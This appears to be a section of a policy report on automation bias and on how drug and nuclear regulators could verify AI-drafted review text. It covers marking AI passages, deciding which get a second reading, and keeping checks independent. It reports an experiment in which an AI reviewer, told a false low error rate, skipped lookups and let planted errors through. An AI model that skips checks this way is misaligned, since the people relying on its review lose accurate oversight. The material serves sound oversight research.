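Checking a tool's output against the sources takes time, and when the tool is usually right, most checks find no errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People can develop this bias without deciding to trust the tool.

If a tool gets one figure in 200 wrong and a reviewer checks 50 figures a day, she will find an error every four days on average. After a few weeks, she may start checking only the figures that look odd. This will seem to work because she won't see the errors in the figures she skips. She may also begin to let the draft guide her reading. For example, she might read the kidney data closely because the draft discusses the kidneys at length, but assume the liver data contain nothing worth reporting because the draft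 doesn't mention the liver.

Experiments support several parts of this sequence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

Experiments in the 1990s showed that people are more likely to miss a problem when they have an automated aid that fails to flag it. The psychologist Linda Skitka ran the experiments for NASA and reported them in *Automation*. In one, 80 students did a simplified flight simulation that required them to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events but failed to announce six. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without the aid missed 0.18. The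 aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the gauges were always right. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so their mistakes did not come from believing it was perfect. Even with those mistakes, they responded correctly to about 89 events, against 84 for the students without the aid. An agency that looked only at average accuracy would call such a tool a success and miss the new kind of error.

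Professional pilots have also acted on false automated alerts. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a simulator study in which pilots shut down an engine because of such an alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

Skitka also tried to find out whether people look at contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look. She asked 70 students to imagine that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. When the question stated how reliable each source was, most students chose the more reliable one. This suggests that the students in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they didn't look at the gauges.

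In another experiment, published in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka's team compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs missed as many events that the aid failed to announce, and followed as many of its wrong instructions, as the individuals did. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions made no difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen each time. Teaching people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not help them notice the unannounced events.

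This result is a warning to any agency that plans only to add a second signature, but it does not show that second readers are useless. The two students in each pair watched the same screen at the same time, and one of them also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. Neither was asked to go through the evidence alone, as an independent second reader would.

### Experiments with doctors

Most of the later experiments come from medicine, and they weaken the idea that people make sound choices once they can see the evidence. One of the largest, conducted in 2022 and early 2023, tested an AI that predicted diagnoses. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure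 or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, according to The Hospitalist. Some predictions came from an accurate model and others from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see visual explanations alongside the predictions.

Stein reports that accurate predictions raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations accompanied the biased predictions, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. At these rates, it takes roughly three or four cases with good advice to make up for one with bad advice. A reliable tool could easily meet that ratio and still cause mistakes that the clinicians would not have made alone.

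*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a breast imaging experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced much larger losses. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

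Experience helped, but the experts still lost almost half their accuracy even though they could see the image themselves. Losses in practice should be smaller, because the experimenters made up the suggestions and few clinics would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

Trials with language models have mostly measured whether doctors do better with them on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. A year later they found that it improved decisions about patients' care but made doctors slower. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, though not demonstrably better than the AI alone. These averages combine cases in which AI helped a doctor with cases in which it misled one.

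*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. The study is relevant to the FDA because the tool it tested cites its sources, which the agency's former AI chief relied on to prevent invented answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided. They then saw the tool's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether the passages supported the answer, and could revise their own answers.

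The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the tool's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 of these cases where they thought that none of the citations supported the tool's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought that at least one did.

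The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so a persuasive wrong answer may have made the citation look better rather than the reverse. But the physicians had committed to an answer first and could see the cited sources, and most still switched to the tool's answer when a source seemed to agree with it. A reviewer using Elsa could therefore open the citation and still accept a plausible misreading.

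More information about how the AI reached its answer may not help much either. In their last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their final judgements were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With only twelve participants, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

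Some recent results are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which eight pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment in 12, which is a tenth of the AI's errors and 0.2% of all observations. Experts can therefore resist bad advice when they are good at the task and can check the answer against the sample.

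Checking an AI answer is much harder when the evidence is a study report of several hundred pages. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an automated answer when it is harder to verify. A reviewer who has to find one patient in an appendix is therefore probably more likely to accept a wrong answer than a pathologist with a slide.

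### Whether slow review protects regulators

Most of these experiments tested decisions that take seconds or minutes, while reviewing a reactor licence can take years. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, examined how that difference affects automation bias. He accepts that slow review removes some of the pressure to take the first answer offered. Reviewers rarely face an emergency, they can go back to the documents, and colleagues will read their work.

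But Stein argues that slow review adds pressures of its own. After months of good results, reviewers may come to believe that checking is unnecessary. A reactor application is hard to take in whole, so they are tempted to rely on a tool that is supposed to have covered everything. If the tool also does the routine comparisons, staff gradually lose the skill they would need to notice its mistakes. When several people review a document, each may assume that someone else has checked the AI's part.

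These pressures act on an organisation over years, so errors can be missed even when no single reviewer is careless. Stein gives the example of the US Patriot missile system, which classified a British and an American aircraft as threats in 2003. Patriot crews shot both down, killing three people. A later analysis attributed this to unwarranted trust in the system, encouraged by training that put too little emphasis on checking its classifications. The crews had far less time to decide than a regulator has, but their training had been inadequate long before the shootings.

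An agency could reply that its procedures are designed to catch this kind of mistake. At the FDA, a medical officer and a statistician both examine the main clinical trials, so a wrong injury count in one review may not match the count in the other. Reviewers must give written reasons, which makes them connect their conclusions to the evidence. They also sign their reviews, and personal responsibility seems to matter. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

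Time helps only if reviewers spend it checking the sources. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate was about the same with and without time pressure, although the errors were larger under pressure. Biased advice also misled the clinicians in the respiratory failure trial, who had no patients waiting.

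Two reviewers can expose each other's mistakes only if they get their figures independently. If both ask Elsa about the same scanned table, both may get the same wrong number. Written reasons lose much of their value when the tool writes them. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in their experiment, it made no significant difference. The pilots who felt accountable may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had never appeared, so even an honest reviewer's memory of checking a figure is weak evidence that the check happened.

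The counterargument is stronger for false statements than for omissions. Colleagues with different knowledge get several chances to notice a false statement, but a supervisor who reads only the review is unlikely to discover what it left out.

There is very little direct evidence from agencies on this question. Stein acknowledges that few nuclear regulators use AI on a large scale and presents the four pressures as risks to anticipate. Nobody appears to have followed a group of reviewers for long enough to see whether their checking declines. In law, Williams finds that researchers have measured how often particular AI tools make errors but not how likely a reader is to catch them. The public evidence on the FDA is mainly the anonymous staff accounts from 2025, which describe errors that somebody noticed. Searches found no published study from the FDA or the NRC that measures how often reviewers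 working with AI catch errors, though either agency could measure this by planting known errors in test documents.

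## Marking AI-generated passages and choosing which get a second reader

A second reader can check AI-generated passages only if the document marks them. Each passage also needs a link to its source, or the reader may spend longer looking for the right page than reading it. Once the passages are marked and linked, the agency can decide which ones are worth a second reading.

### How finely to mark AI text

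The least precise option is a note at the top of a section saying that Elsa helped draft it. The note takes seconds to write and survives later editing, but the second reader can't tell which sentences came from the tool. Once nearly all sections contain some AI text, the note will no longer help anyone decide which sections to check.

Marking individual sentences works for prose because a sentence usually makes one or two claims that a reader can compare with a source. Tables need a mark on each cell. A table of adverse events may contain sixty numbers from several study reports, and if the whole table has only one link, the second reader has to search all those reports to check a single number.

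Sentence marks don't help with omissions. In the liver example, the draft has no sentence about the patient whose liver failed, so there is nothing to mark. If a section-level note lists the documents the tool had, the second reader can see whether the appendix was among them.

Software can mark AI-generated text as it inserts it, which is more reliable than asking reviewers to remember to do so. But the marks may disappear when a reviewer retypes a figure or copies a paragraph from a chat window into a word processor. Reviewers can mark such text by hand, though someone who has spent an hour reworking a paragraph may feel it is now their own and leave it unmarked. An agency could find some of the unmarked passages by comparing finished documents with the outputs stored in the tool's usage log.

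An AI-generated sentence should keep its mark however much a reviewer edits it, because editing doesn't change where the claim came from. When the medical officer polishes the sentence about the liver, for example, she leaves the figure of 4 as the AI wrote it. She can remove the mark once she has gone back to the study report, rewritten the claim from it, and noted that she did so. The mark should also stay on the sentence in the cross-discipline review, since otherwise the figure will look like her own count.

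When a reviewer writes a paragraph and asks the tool to tidy it, the tool may change "may cause" to "causes" or drop a condition. The quickest way to catch such changes is to compare the two versions with a program that highlights the differences.

Medical writers who draft documents for drug companies face the same problem. AMWA Northern California's *The Verification Bottleneck* describes a 2026 conference talk in which Joshua Kim advised them to define who is responsible at each handoff when a document mixes human and AI contributions. Kim pointed out that people who write a report themselves learn the data along the way, including why certain numbers look odd, while someone reviewing an AI draft has to reconstruct that knowledge. Human writers also hedge when they are unsure, and reviewers have learned to check those passages first, but a language model's text can sound just as confident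 when it is wrong.

### What to keep with each passage

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes an "evidence packet" for every value that software extracts from an invoice or bank statement. The packet includes the value, the exact text on the page and its location, the row and column, and any rule the software used to convert it. The proposal is theoretical, and Lonkar did not test it on reviewers. Most of the proposal carries over to regulatory documents, with a few additions for text that a language model wrote.

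| What to keep | In the liver example | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the source | Study report, page, table row and column | The second reader can open the right page at once |
| Image of the source text | The printed row, with 14 of 612 | Exposes a misread digit |
| The tool's reading, and any conversion | 4 of 612 | Separates a misreading from a faulty calculation |
| Documents the tool had | Study report, with or without the appendix | Suggests where to look for omissions |
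| Tool and model version, with the date | The version of Elsa in use that day | Helps staff find similar errors |
| Prompt | A request to summarise liver safety | Shows whether the reviewer asked about individual patients |
| Original output | The sentence before the medical officer polished it | Preserves the evidence after someone corrects the draft |
| First reader's checks | Which figures she compared with the report | Prevents others from assuming that she checked everything |

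The source excerpt should be an image of the page. If the software misreads 14 as 4 when it converts the scan into text, an excerpt from the converted text will also contain a 4 and appear to confirm the mistake. Lonkar also wants reviewers to be able to inspect the original image, and keeps "illegible", "absent" and "not applicable" as separate entries so that a blank cell is not mistaken for a zero.

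Some passages will have no source to link to, for example when staff use Elsa without a document library. A factual claim that the tool drafted without a source should go back to the first reader, who can find a source or delete the claim.

Kim warned that an audit trail detailed enough to be useful can take as long to review as the document itself. The second reader needs the location and page image for every passage, but the prompt and version can stay hidden until someone finds an error.

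### Checking everything, the important passages or a sample

Giving every AI-generated passage a second reading is the simplest policy, and nobody has to predict where the errors will be. It also takes the most staff time. Readers who go through hundreds of correct passages may start to skim, as first readers do.

An agency can instead choose passages for a second reading according to the consequences of an error. In the clinical study reports that Kim discussed, the ethics section is mostly standard text and carries little risk, whereas the clinical overview in a submission requires judgement about what the data mean. Lonkar sorts extracted facts by how people will use them, into five classes that range from cosmetic to critical for safety or legal compliance. A date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. A patient count in a background paragraph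 may need no second reading until someone uses it to calculate a rate of liver injury.

This policy can miss errors because people have to decide in advance which passages matter. A random sample includes passages that nobody suspected, and it gives an estimate of how often the tool is wrong. But a 10% sample misses about 90% of the remaining errors, so it cannot replace reading the critical passages.

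### When a second reading pays

Whether a second reading is worth the time depends partly on how likely it is to catch an error the first reader missed. Let *p* be the probability that an AI-generated passage contains a material error, meaning one that could affect a decision. If the first reader misses a share *m* of these errors, the probability that an error remains when the second reader starts is *p* × *m*. If the second reader catches a share *d* of the remaining errors, the probability that the second reading catches an error is *p* × *m* × *d*.

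If an escaped error costs *L* hours to deal with, the second reading saves *p* × *m* × *d* × *L* hours on average. It takes *c* hours, so it pays when

*p* × *m* × *d* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*m* × *d* × *L*).

Suppose a second reading takes a quarter of an hour, the first reader misses 30% of errors, and the second reader catches 60% of those. If an error that both readers miss creates 20 hours of later work, the second reading saves time on average when the probability of an error before the first reading is above 0.25 / (0.3 × 0.6 × 20), or 6.9%. If the error creates 200 hours of work, the threshold falls to 0.69%.

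Lonkar derives a similar rule for a single reviewer, under which review is worthwhile when the probability of an error exceeds *c*/*L* plus the probability that an error remains after the review. The rule for second readings must also include *m*, because the first reader has already removed most of the errors.

The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. Good source links might cut the reading time to seven and a half minutes, which would halve the threshold. The threshold would double if the second reader caught only 30% of what the first missed, which can happen when both tend to overlook the same things. The rule also doesn't account for false alarms, in which the second reader changes a sentence that was right.

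Omissions change several inputs to the threshold. A second reader can compare a sentence with a table in 15 minutes but may need four hours to go through a study report and notice what the summary left out. The first reader is also more likely to have missed an omission. With *c* at 4 hours, *m* at 0.8, *d* at 0.6 and *L* at 200 hours, the threshold is 4.2%. The toxicology summaries that Eser and colleagues tested lacked so much essential detail that similar drafts would probably exceed it.

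*L* is the hardest input to set. An agency can estimate the hours needed to reopen a review and correct the documents that repeated the error, but it has no obvious way to convert a patient's liver failure into hours. For the figures on which an approval rests, the practical answer is to set *L* high enough that they always get a second reading.

### An example with 400 passages

Suppose a review team has 400 AI-generated passages. Twenty contain a material error, so *p* is 5%. The first reader catches 14 of them and misses six, so *m* is 0.3. All figures in this example are invented.

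A second reading of all 400 passages takes 100 hours. With *d* at 0.6, it catches 3.6 of the six remaining errors on average. That is about 28 hours of reading for each error caught, which is worthwhile only if missing the error would be worse than spending those hours.

In practice, an escaped error will take longer to deal with in some passages than in others. Suppose it would take 200 hours in 100 of the passages and 20 hours in the other 300, and that errors are equally common in both groups. The policies then compare as follows.

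| Passages that get a second reading | Hours of reading | Errors caught, on average | Hours saved later | Net gain in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 100 | 3.6 | 234 | 134 |
| The 100 high-consequence passages | 25 | 0.9 | 180 | 155 |
| A random 40 | 10 | 0.4 | 23 | 13 |
| The 100, plus a random 30 of the rest | 32.5 | 1.2 | 185 | 153 |

Reading only the high-consequence passages gives the largest net gain, but it leaves about five of the six errors in the documents. Reading everything leaves between two and three. The net gains differ by only 21 hours, and that difference depends on the guess that a minor error takes up 20 hours. If the true figure is above 28 hours, reading everything gives the larger net gain.

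Checking another 30 passages, chosen at random, adds about two hours net. The agency can learn little about the tool from one such sample, but after ten reviews it will have checked 300 supposedly minor passages and will know more about whether they were as safe as it assumed.

### *Counting the Bandages*

The break-even rule assumes that every second reading takes 15 minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) considers how long a person should keep looking.

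In Lijo's model, a draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The first minutes of checking are therefore the most likely to find it. Fixing an error takes *R* minutes, and missing one loses *L* minutes.

Checking saves time only when *q* is above κ/(*L* − *R*). If it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error (κ), 10 to fix it (*R*) and 600 to deal with one that gets through (*L*), the threshold is about 0.85%. Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(*q*/threshold), which is about 12 minutes for a tool that is wrong 10% of the time and less than a minute for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

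At these checking times, 0.85% of drafts end up with an escaped error with either tool, because the person spends less time checking the better tool's drafts, which exactly cancels its advantage. In this model, a better tool makes the work faster but doesn't reduce escaped errors until its error rate falls below the threshold. Faster checking does reduce them, which is a good reason to invest in source links.

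Someone who believes a tool is ten times more reliable than it is can save about 12 minutes per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall, after counting the errors that escape. Someone who is ten times too suspicious loses only 7 minutes. The exact figures depend on the assumed search curve. In simulations with other curves, the escape rate was no longer constant, but people who trusted the tool too much still never did better work.

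Lijo tested parts of the model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. It received short briefs with nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Each brief was either correct or contained one planted error, such as swapped digits or a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

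When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer almost always checked either every figure or none, switching between the two near the break-even point. At rates of 10% or more, it checked every figure and no errors got through. Lijo then gave it 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

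A warning made little difference. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing. The errors escaped because it didn't look up the lines that exposed them. Across all these reviews, whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the wrong figure.

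The experiment tested one model on one kind of task, with the costs written into its instructions, and Lijo states that the results are not direct evidence about people. Nine lookups were enough to check everything, whereas a reviewer with a long study report can search for hours and still miss something. The seeded errors were all wrong numbers, so the test did not cover omissions. Lijo also planned to test how the reviewer handled the drafting model's own errors, but that model made none in 140 briefs.

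People may also fail for other reasons. The students in Skitka's flight simulation underrated their automated aid and still missed events. An agency should give its second readers accurate error rates, but it can't assume that this will make them check. The result applies more directly to using a second AI model as the checker. Instructions that describe the first tool as reliable could stop the second model from checking its work.

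### Reducing the checks in stages

An agency doesn't know *p* when it starts using a tool. It can begin by checking every passage and cut back as evidence builds. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for twelve months for Nolla Health, whose app scans a patient's face and chooses an acne treatment. The pilot began on 5 October and covers eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

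Physicians review each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. HealthDay reports that they will check at least 10% once a month, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample.

To qualify for each reduction, Nolla needs physicians to agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The app must also never miss a "hard stop", a case it should have passed to a physician because the drug is unsuitable for the patient. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy among the exclusions and says the company must report patient harm within 24 hours.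 The prescription record identifies each AI-initiated prescription and the physician responsible for it, much as a marked passage would.

An older Utah pilot, which uses Doctronic's software to renew existing prescriptions, also began with physicians reviewing every recommendation. They agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, so these cases were not necessarily AI errors.

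The agreement rate can also make the AI look more accurate than it is, because automation bias may lead physicians to accept a wrong choice.

A check of 100 patients provides little evidence about rare errors. As a rule of thumb, if a check of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 patients. The evidence on hard stops is even weaker, because only patients who should have triggered one count. If there were five such patients and the app caught all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of all such patients.

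Lijo uses the same reasoning to work out when someone can safely stop checking. To stop at the break-even thresholds above, an agency would need about 42 AI-generated passages in a row without a material error if an escaped error adds 20 hours of work, and about 430 if it adds 200. Even a perfect record on all 400 passages in the example would not justify dropping the second reading of the high-consequence ones.

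The count applies only to one kind of passage and one version of the tool. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget on the Doctronic pilot, warned that a company may change a tool significantly after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The FDA has already replaced the model behind Elsa. After such a change, the agency should go back to checking every passage, at least until it has enough clean ones from the new version.

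A regulator would also need to change Utah's second stage. Reviewing a prescription after the patient has received it is tolerable when the likely side effects are redness and dry skin, but in a drug review the later check would have to come before someone signs the approval letter.

### Staff and deadlines

The FDA has few people to spare for second readings. The agency says it lost one-fifth of its review staff in 2025 (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). In June 2026 it was trying to hire about 2,200 people across the agency and had about 600 going through clearance (BioSpace, 2026, *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year’s DOGE cuts*). By the end of September, its drug centre had a net gain of 10 employees and its biologics centre had lost 36 (BioSpace, 2026, *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*). In November, a lawyer quoted in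 *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) did not expect the shortage to end soon.

Reviewers also work to deadlines that the FDA has agreed with industry in return for fees. Analysts at the bank Jefferies wrote in October that the agency seemed to be meeting them. Other analysts speculated that a lack of staff had delayed a decision on a drug for a rare lung disease.

The 100 hours needed to read all 400 passages twice would keep a qualified reviewer from working on another application for two and a half weeks. An agency short of staff can account for this by raising *c*. If an hour of a reviewer's time is worth two hours elsewhere, both thresholds double. But a shortage can also overwork first readers, who probably miss more errors as a result, and this raises *m* and makes the second reading more valuable.

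A stronger objection is that double reading uses up the time that AI saves. Kim argued that companies already lose most of the gain while reviewing drafts. In Lijo's analysis of GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI on professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to write one. Even if every draft were perfect, the work could go at most 3.6 times as fast.

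A second review of the same length would lower that limit to about 1.8. If experts also had to redo every draft they didn't rate above their own work (61% of GPT-5's drafts), the whole process would take longer than working without AI. Drafts from newer models should need fewer repairs, and a second reader who starts with good source links should need less than 109 minutes. Even so, requiring two full readings of every draft could easily cancel the benefit of a drafting tool.

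The objection is much weaker against selective reading. Suppose the tool saves 15 minutes on each of the 400 passages, and a second reading takes just as long. Reading all of them twice would use up the 100 hours saved, but rereading only the 100 high-consequence passages would take 25. An agency that skips those checks may also lose the time it saves to correcting missed errors later. In one experiment that Lijo reanalysed, consultants who had GPT-4 and some training in using it finished a difficult task in 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. Lijo calculated that using AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer could be corrected in less than about 47 minutes.

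The FDA could find some of the readers it needs by sharing staff. Karim Mikhail, the head of its biologics centre, said in June that the agency was already lending experts between teams when workloads differed. If that didn't supply enough readers, a review division following Lonkar's rule for automated processing would let Elsa draft fewer of the passages on which an approval depends, rather than raise the threshold until the work fits the people available. Under that rule, a system doesn't qualify if no threshold meets both the limits on errors and the limits on reviewers' time.

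## Keeping the second reading independent

In the example with 400 passages, six errors remained after the first reader finished, and the calculation assumed that a second reader would catch 60% of them. The actual share depends partly on what he sees first. In an *independent check*, he works out the answer from the source material before he sees the first reader's answer or the tool's. In a *primed check*, someone tells or shows him the expected answer first, and he has to notice if it is wrong.

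Stein recommends independent checks for AI-assisted nuclear reviews, in which a qualified reviewer forms an initial assessment before seeing the AI output. He would limit these checks to findings that matter for safety, because catching errors elsewhere may not justify the cost.

### The procedure

The second reader must be able to do the original task, so he will normally come from the same discipline as the first reader. He should not have worked on the draft, seen the tool's output or asked the tool the same question. It is better for a project manager to assign him than for the first reader to choose him. He should not report to the first reader, since he might then hesitate to contradict her. A team leader can do the job if he has not yet read the draft.

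The second reader receives the complete source documents, including the appendices and original scans, along with written questions and definitions. In the liver example, one question would be how many patients in each group had a serious liver injury, with a definition of "serious" and a cutoff date for the count. Without a common definition, two careful people can reach different numbers. Another question should be open, such as which individual cases a decision-maker would want to know about.

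The project manager withholds the draft and the tool's summary from the second reader. The manager also withholds the source links and page images for each passage, because a link to the summary table would steer the second reader away from the appendix. If the first reader writes the second reader's questions after working on the draft, she will not ask about the liver failure, because she has never heard of it. Using standard questions for each type of study, fixed before anyone runs the tool, avoids this problem.

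Before he opens the draft, the second reader writes down his answers, the pages they came from, and which parts he read. A note that he read the liver tables and the appendix but skipped the individual case histories is more useful to later reviewers than a signature. Stein also wants reviewers to document their doubts and the alternative interpretations they considered. The software should then lock the entry. If the second reader later changes his mind, the record should keep both versions.

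The second reader compares his answers with the draft only after he has finished them. His questions will not cover every AI-generated passage he has to validate, so he also checks the remaining passages against their sources. If his answer agrees with the draft, he can usually move on, though agreement is weak evidence if both readers took the figure from the same blurred scan.

Many disagreements end as soon as both readers look at the same page. For example, if the study report lists 14 liver injuries and the draft gives a different number, the first reader corrects the draft. Sometimes the second reader is wrong, for instance because he counted a patient twice.

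Other disagreements are about judgement. Suppose the patient whose liver failed had also been taking large doses of paracetamol. The first reader blames the paracetamol, while the second thinks the new drug contributed. The readers can't settle this from the study report, so a third qualified person should decide after reading the case record and both written answers, preferably without knowing who wrote which. At the FDA, the discipline team leader is the obvious choice, unless they were the second reader. The division's summary review already has to record disagreements and how the team resolved them, so the decision and reasons can go there.

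A majority vote would be a poor way to settle such cases. If the tool's answer counts as a vote and the first reader relied on the tool, that answer in effect counts twice.

The procedure also depends on how managers treat people who disagree. Stein warns that formally requiring independent review will not be enough if reviewers who challenge an AI finding face schedule pressure or damage to their reputation for it. Colleagues will not welcome a second reader reopening a finished section a week before the deadline.

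### DOCUEVAL

Software can enforce this order. In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) describe a tool they built at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, for evaluating documents such as grant proposals and research papers. The user uploads a document and the criteria for judging it, and a language model assesses one criterion at a time. Reviewers have to complete their own evaluation before the software shows them the AI's. It then displays the two side by side and highlights the differences.

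For each criterion, the reviewer also gets the AI's justification, excerpts from the document, and the policy clauses or guidelines behind the result. Reviewers can flag faulty reasoning and explain what is wrong with it, and the software logs their comments.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated DOCUEVAL by simulating the review of one research paper for a software engineering conference, using criteria such as novelty and rigour. They did not test whether reviewers who assess first catch more errors, so the tool is an example of how to build the procedure, but there is no evidence yet that it works.

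A drug regulator would have to adapt the sequence in DOCUEVAL, where the reviewer starts without AI. At the FDA, the first reader has already worked with the tool's draft, so the second reader would have to assess the document before seeing that draft.

The AI's excerpts are meant to let reviewers verify claims without repeating the whole evaluation, but they also carry a risk because they naturally support the AI's conclusion. A second reader who has correctly counted 14 injuries might change his answer after seeing a convincing excerpt with a 4 in it, much as physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues abandoned correct answers when a citation seemed to support the tool. Requiring a page reference for every changed answer would make this less likely.

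### Three ways to do a second reading

A second reader who repeats the task blind can find both false statements and omissions, because they make their own list of what matters. Their reading may also differ from the first in ways that are not errors. Two competent toxicologists may emphasise different findings from the same study, and someone has to spend time separating these differences from real mistakes.

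Checking each claim against its source is quicker and works well for numbers, quotations and citations. It does not reveal omissions, however, and seeing the claim first primes the reader. Software could reduce the priming by blanking out the figures. The reader would see "Serious liver injury occurred in ___ of the 612 patients," open the source page and type in the missing number. But the link would still lead to the page the tool used, so if the tool took its figure from the wrong table, the reader would probably copy the same wrong figure.

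Someone who reads only the finished draft can spot contradictions, missing standard sections and claims that make no technical sense. The analysts who objected to a 600-megawatt reactor in a facility limited to 20 megawatts needed only their own knowledge of the facility. Such knowledge would not have helped with the liver data, because 4 injuries on the drug and 3 on placebo is a plausible result.

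Searches found no published comparison of how much staff time these designs take. The times below are assumptions for a liver section with eight AI-generated passages. As in the earlier example, going through a study report takes four hours and checking one passage takes 15 minutes.

| Design | Finds | Tends to miss | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the task blind | False statements and omissions | Misreadings that both readers make, and claims his questions did not cover | 4 hours |
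| Checking each claim against its source | Wrong numbers, invented studies, misread passages | Omissions, and figures from the wrong table | 2 hours |
| Reading the finished draft | Contradictions, implausible claims, missing standard parts | Plausible wrong numbers and most omissions | 20 minutes |

An agency can combine the designs. The second reader might answer the two or three decisive questions blind, then check the other claims, and finally read the section through. The steps have to follow this order because a reader who has seen the draft can no longer answer blind.

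Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, propose a similar division of effort for research reviews that use AI. The AI may fill in descriptive details such as a study's country or design, which people verify quickly. It may also suggest themes and categories, but people must make the final decision. A person must check every sample size, event count and effect estimate against the source. Before a team relies on an AI tool, people and the tool judge the same set of pilot cases, with the people partly or fully blinded, and the team resolves the differences. Moghaddam and Alipour refined these guidelines with 21 experts but have not measured how many errors the guidelines catch.

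### Calculating the effect of dependence

*Dependence* is the degree to which a miss by the first reader makes a miss by the second more likely. Engineers who estimate the risk of reactor accidents have dealt with it for decades, because plant operators check each other's work. The standard formulas come from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980; NUREG/CR-1278), written for the NRC. It divides dependence into five levels, from zero to complete.

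Let *N* be the share of errors that the second reader would miss working alone. At zero dependence, he misses the same share of the errors that the first reader missed, and at complete dependence he misses all of them. Low dependence moves his miss rate for these errors 5% of the way from *N* to 1, moderate dependence about 15%, and high dependence 50%. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) gives the same fractions, multiplied by the probability of the first failure.

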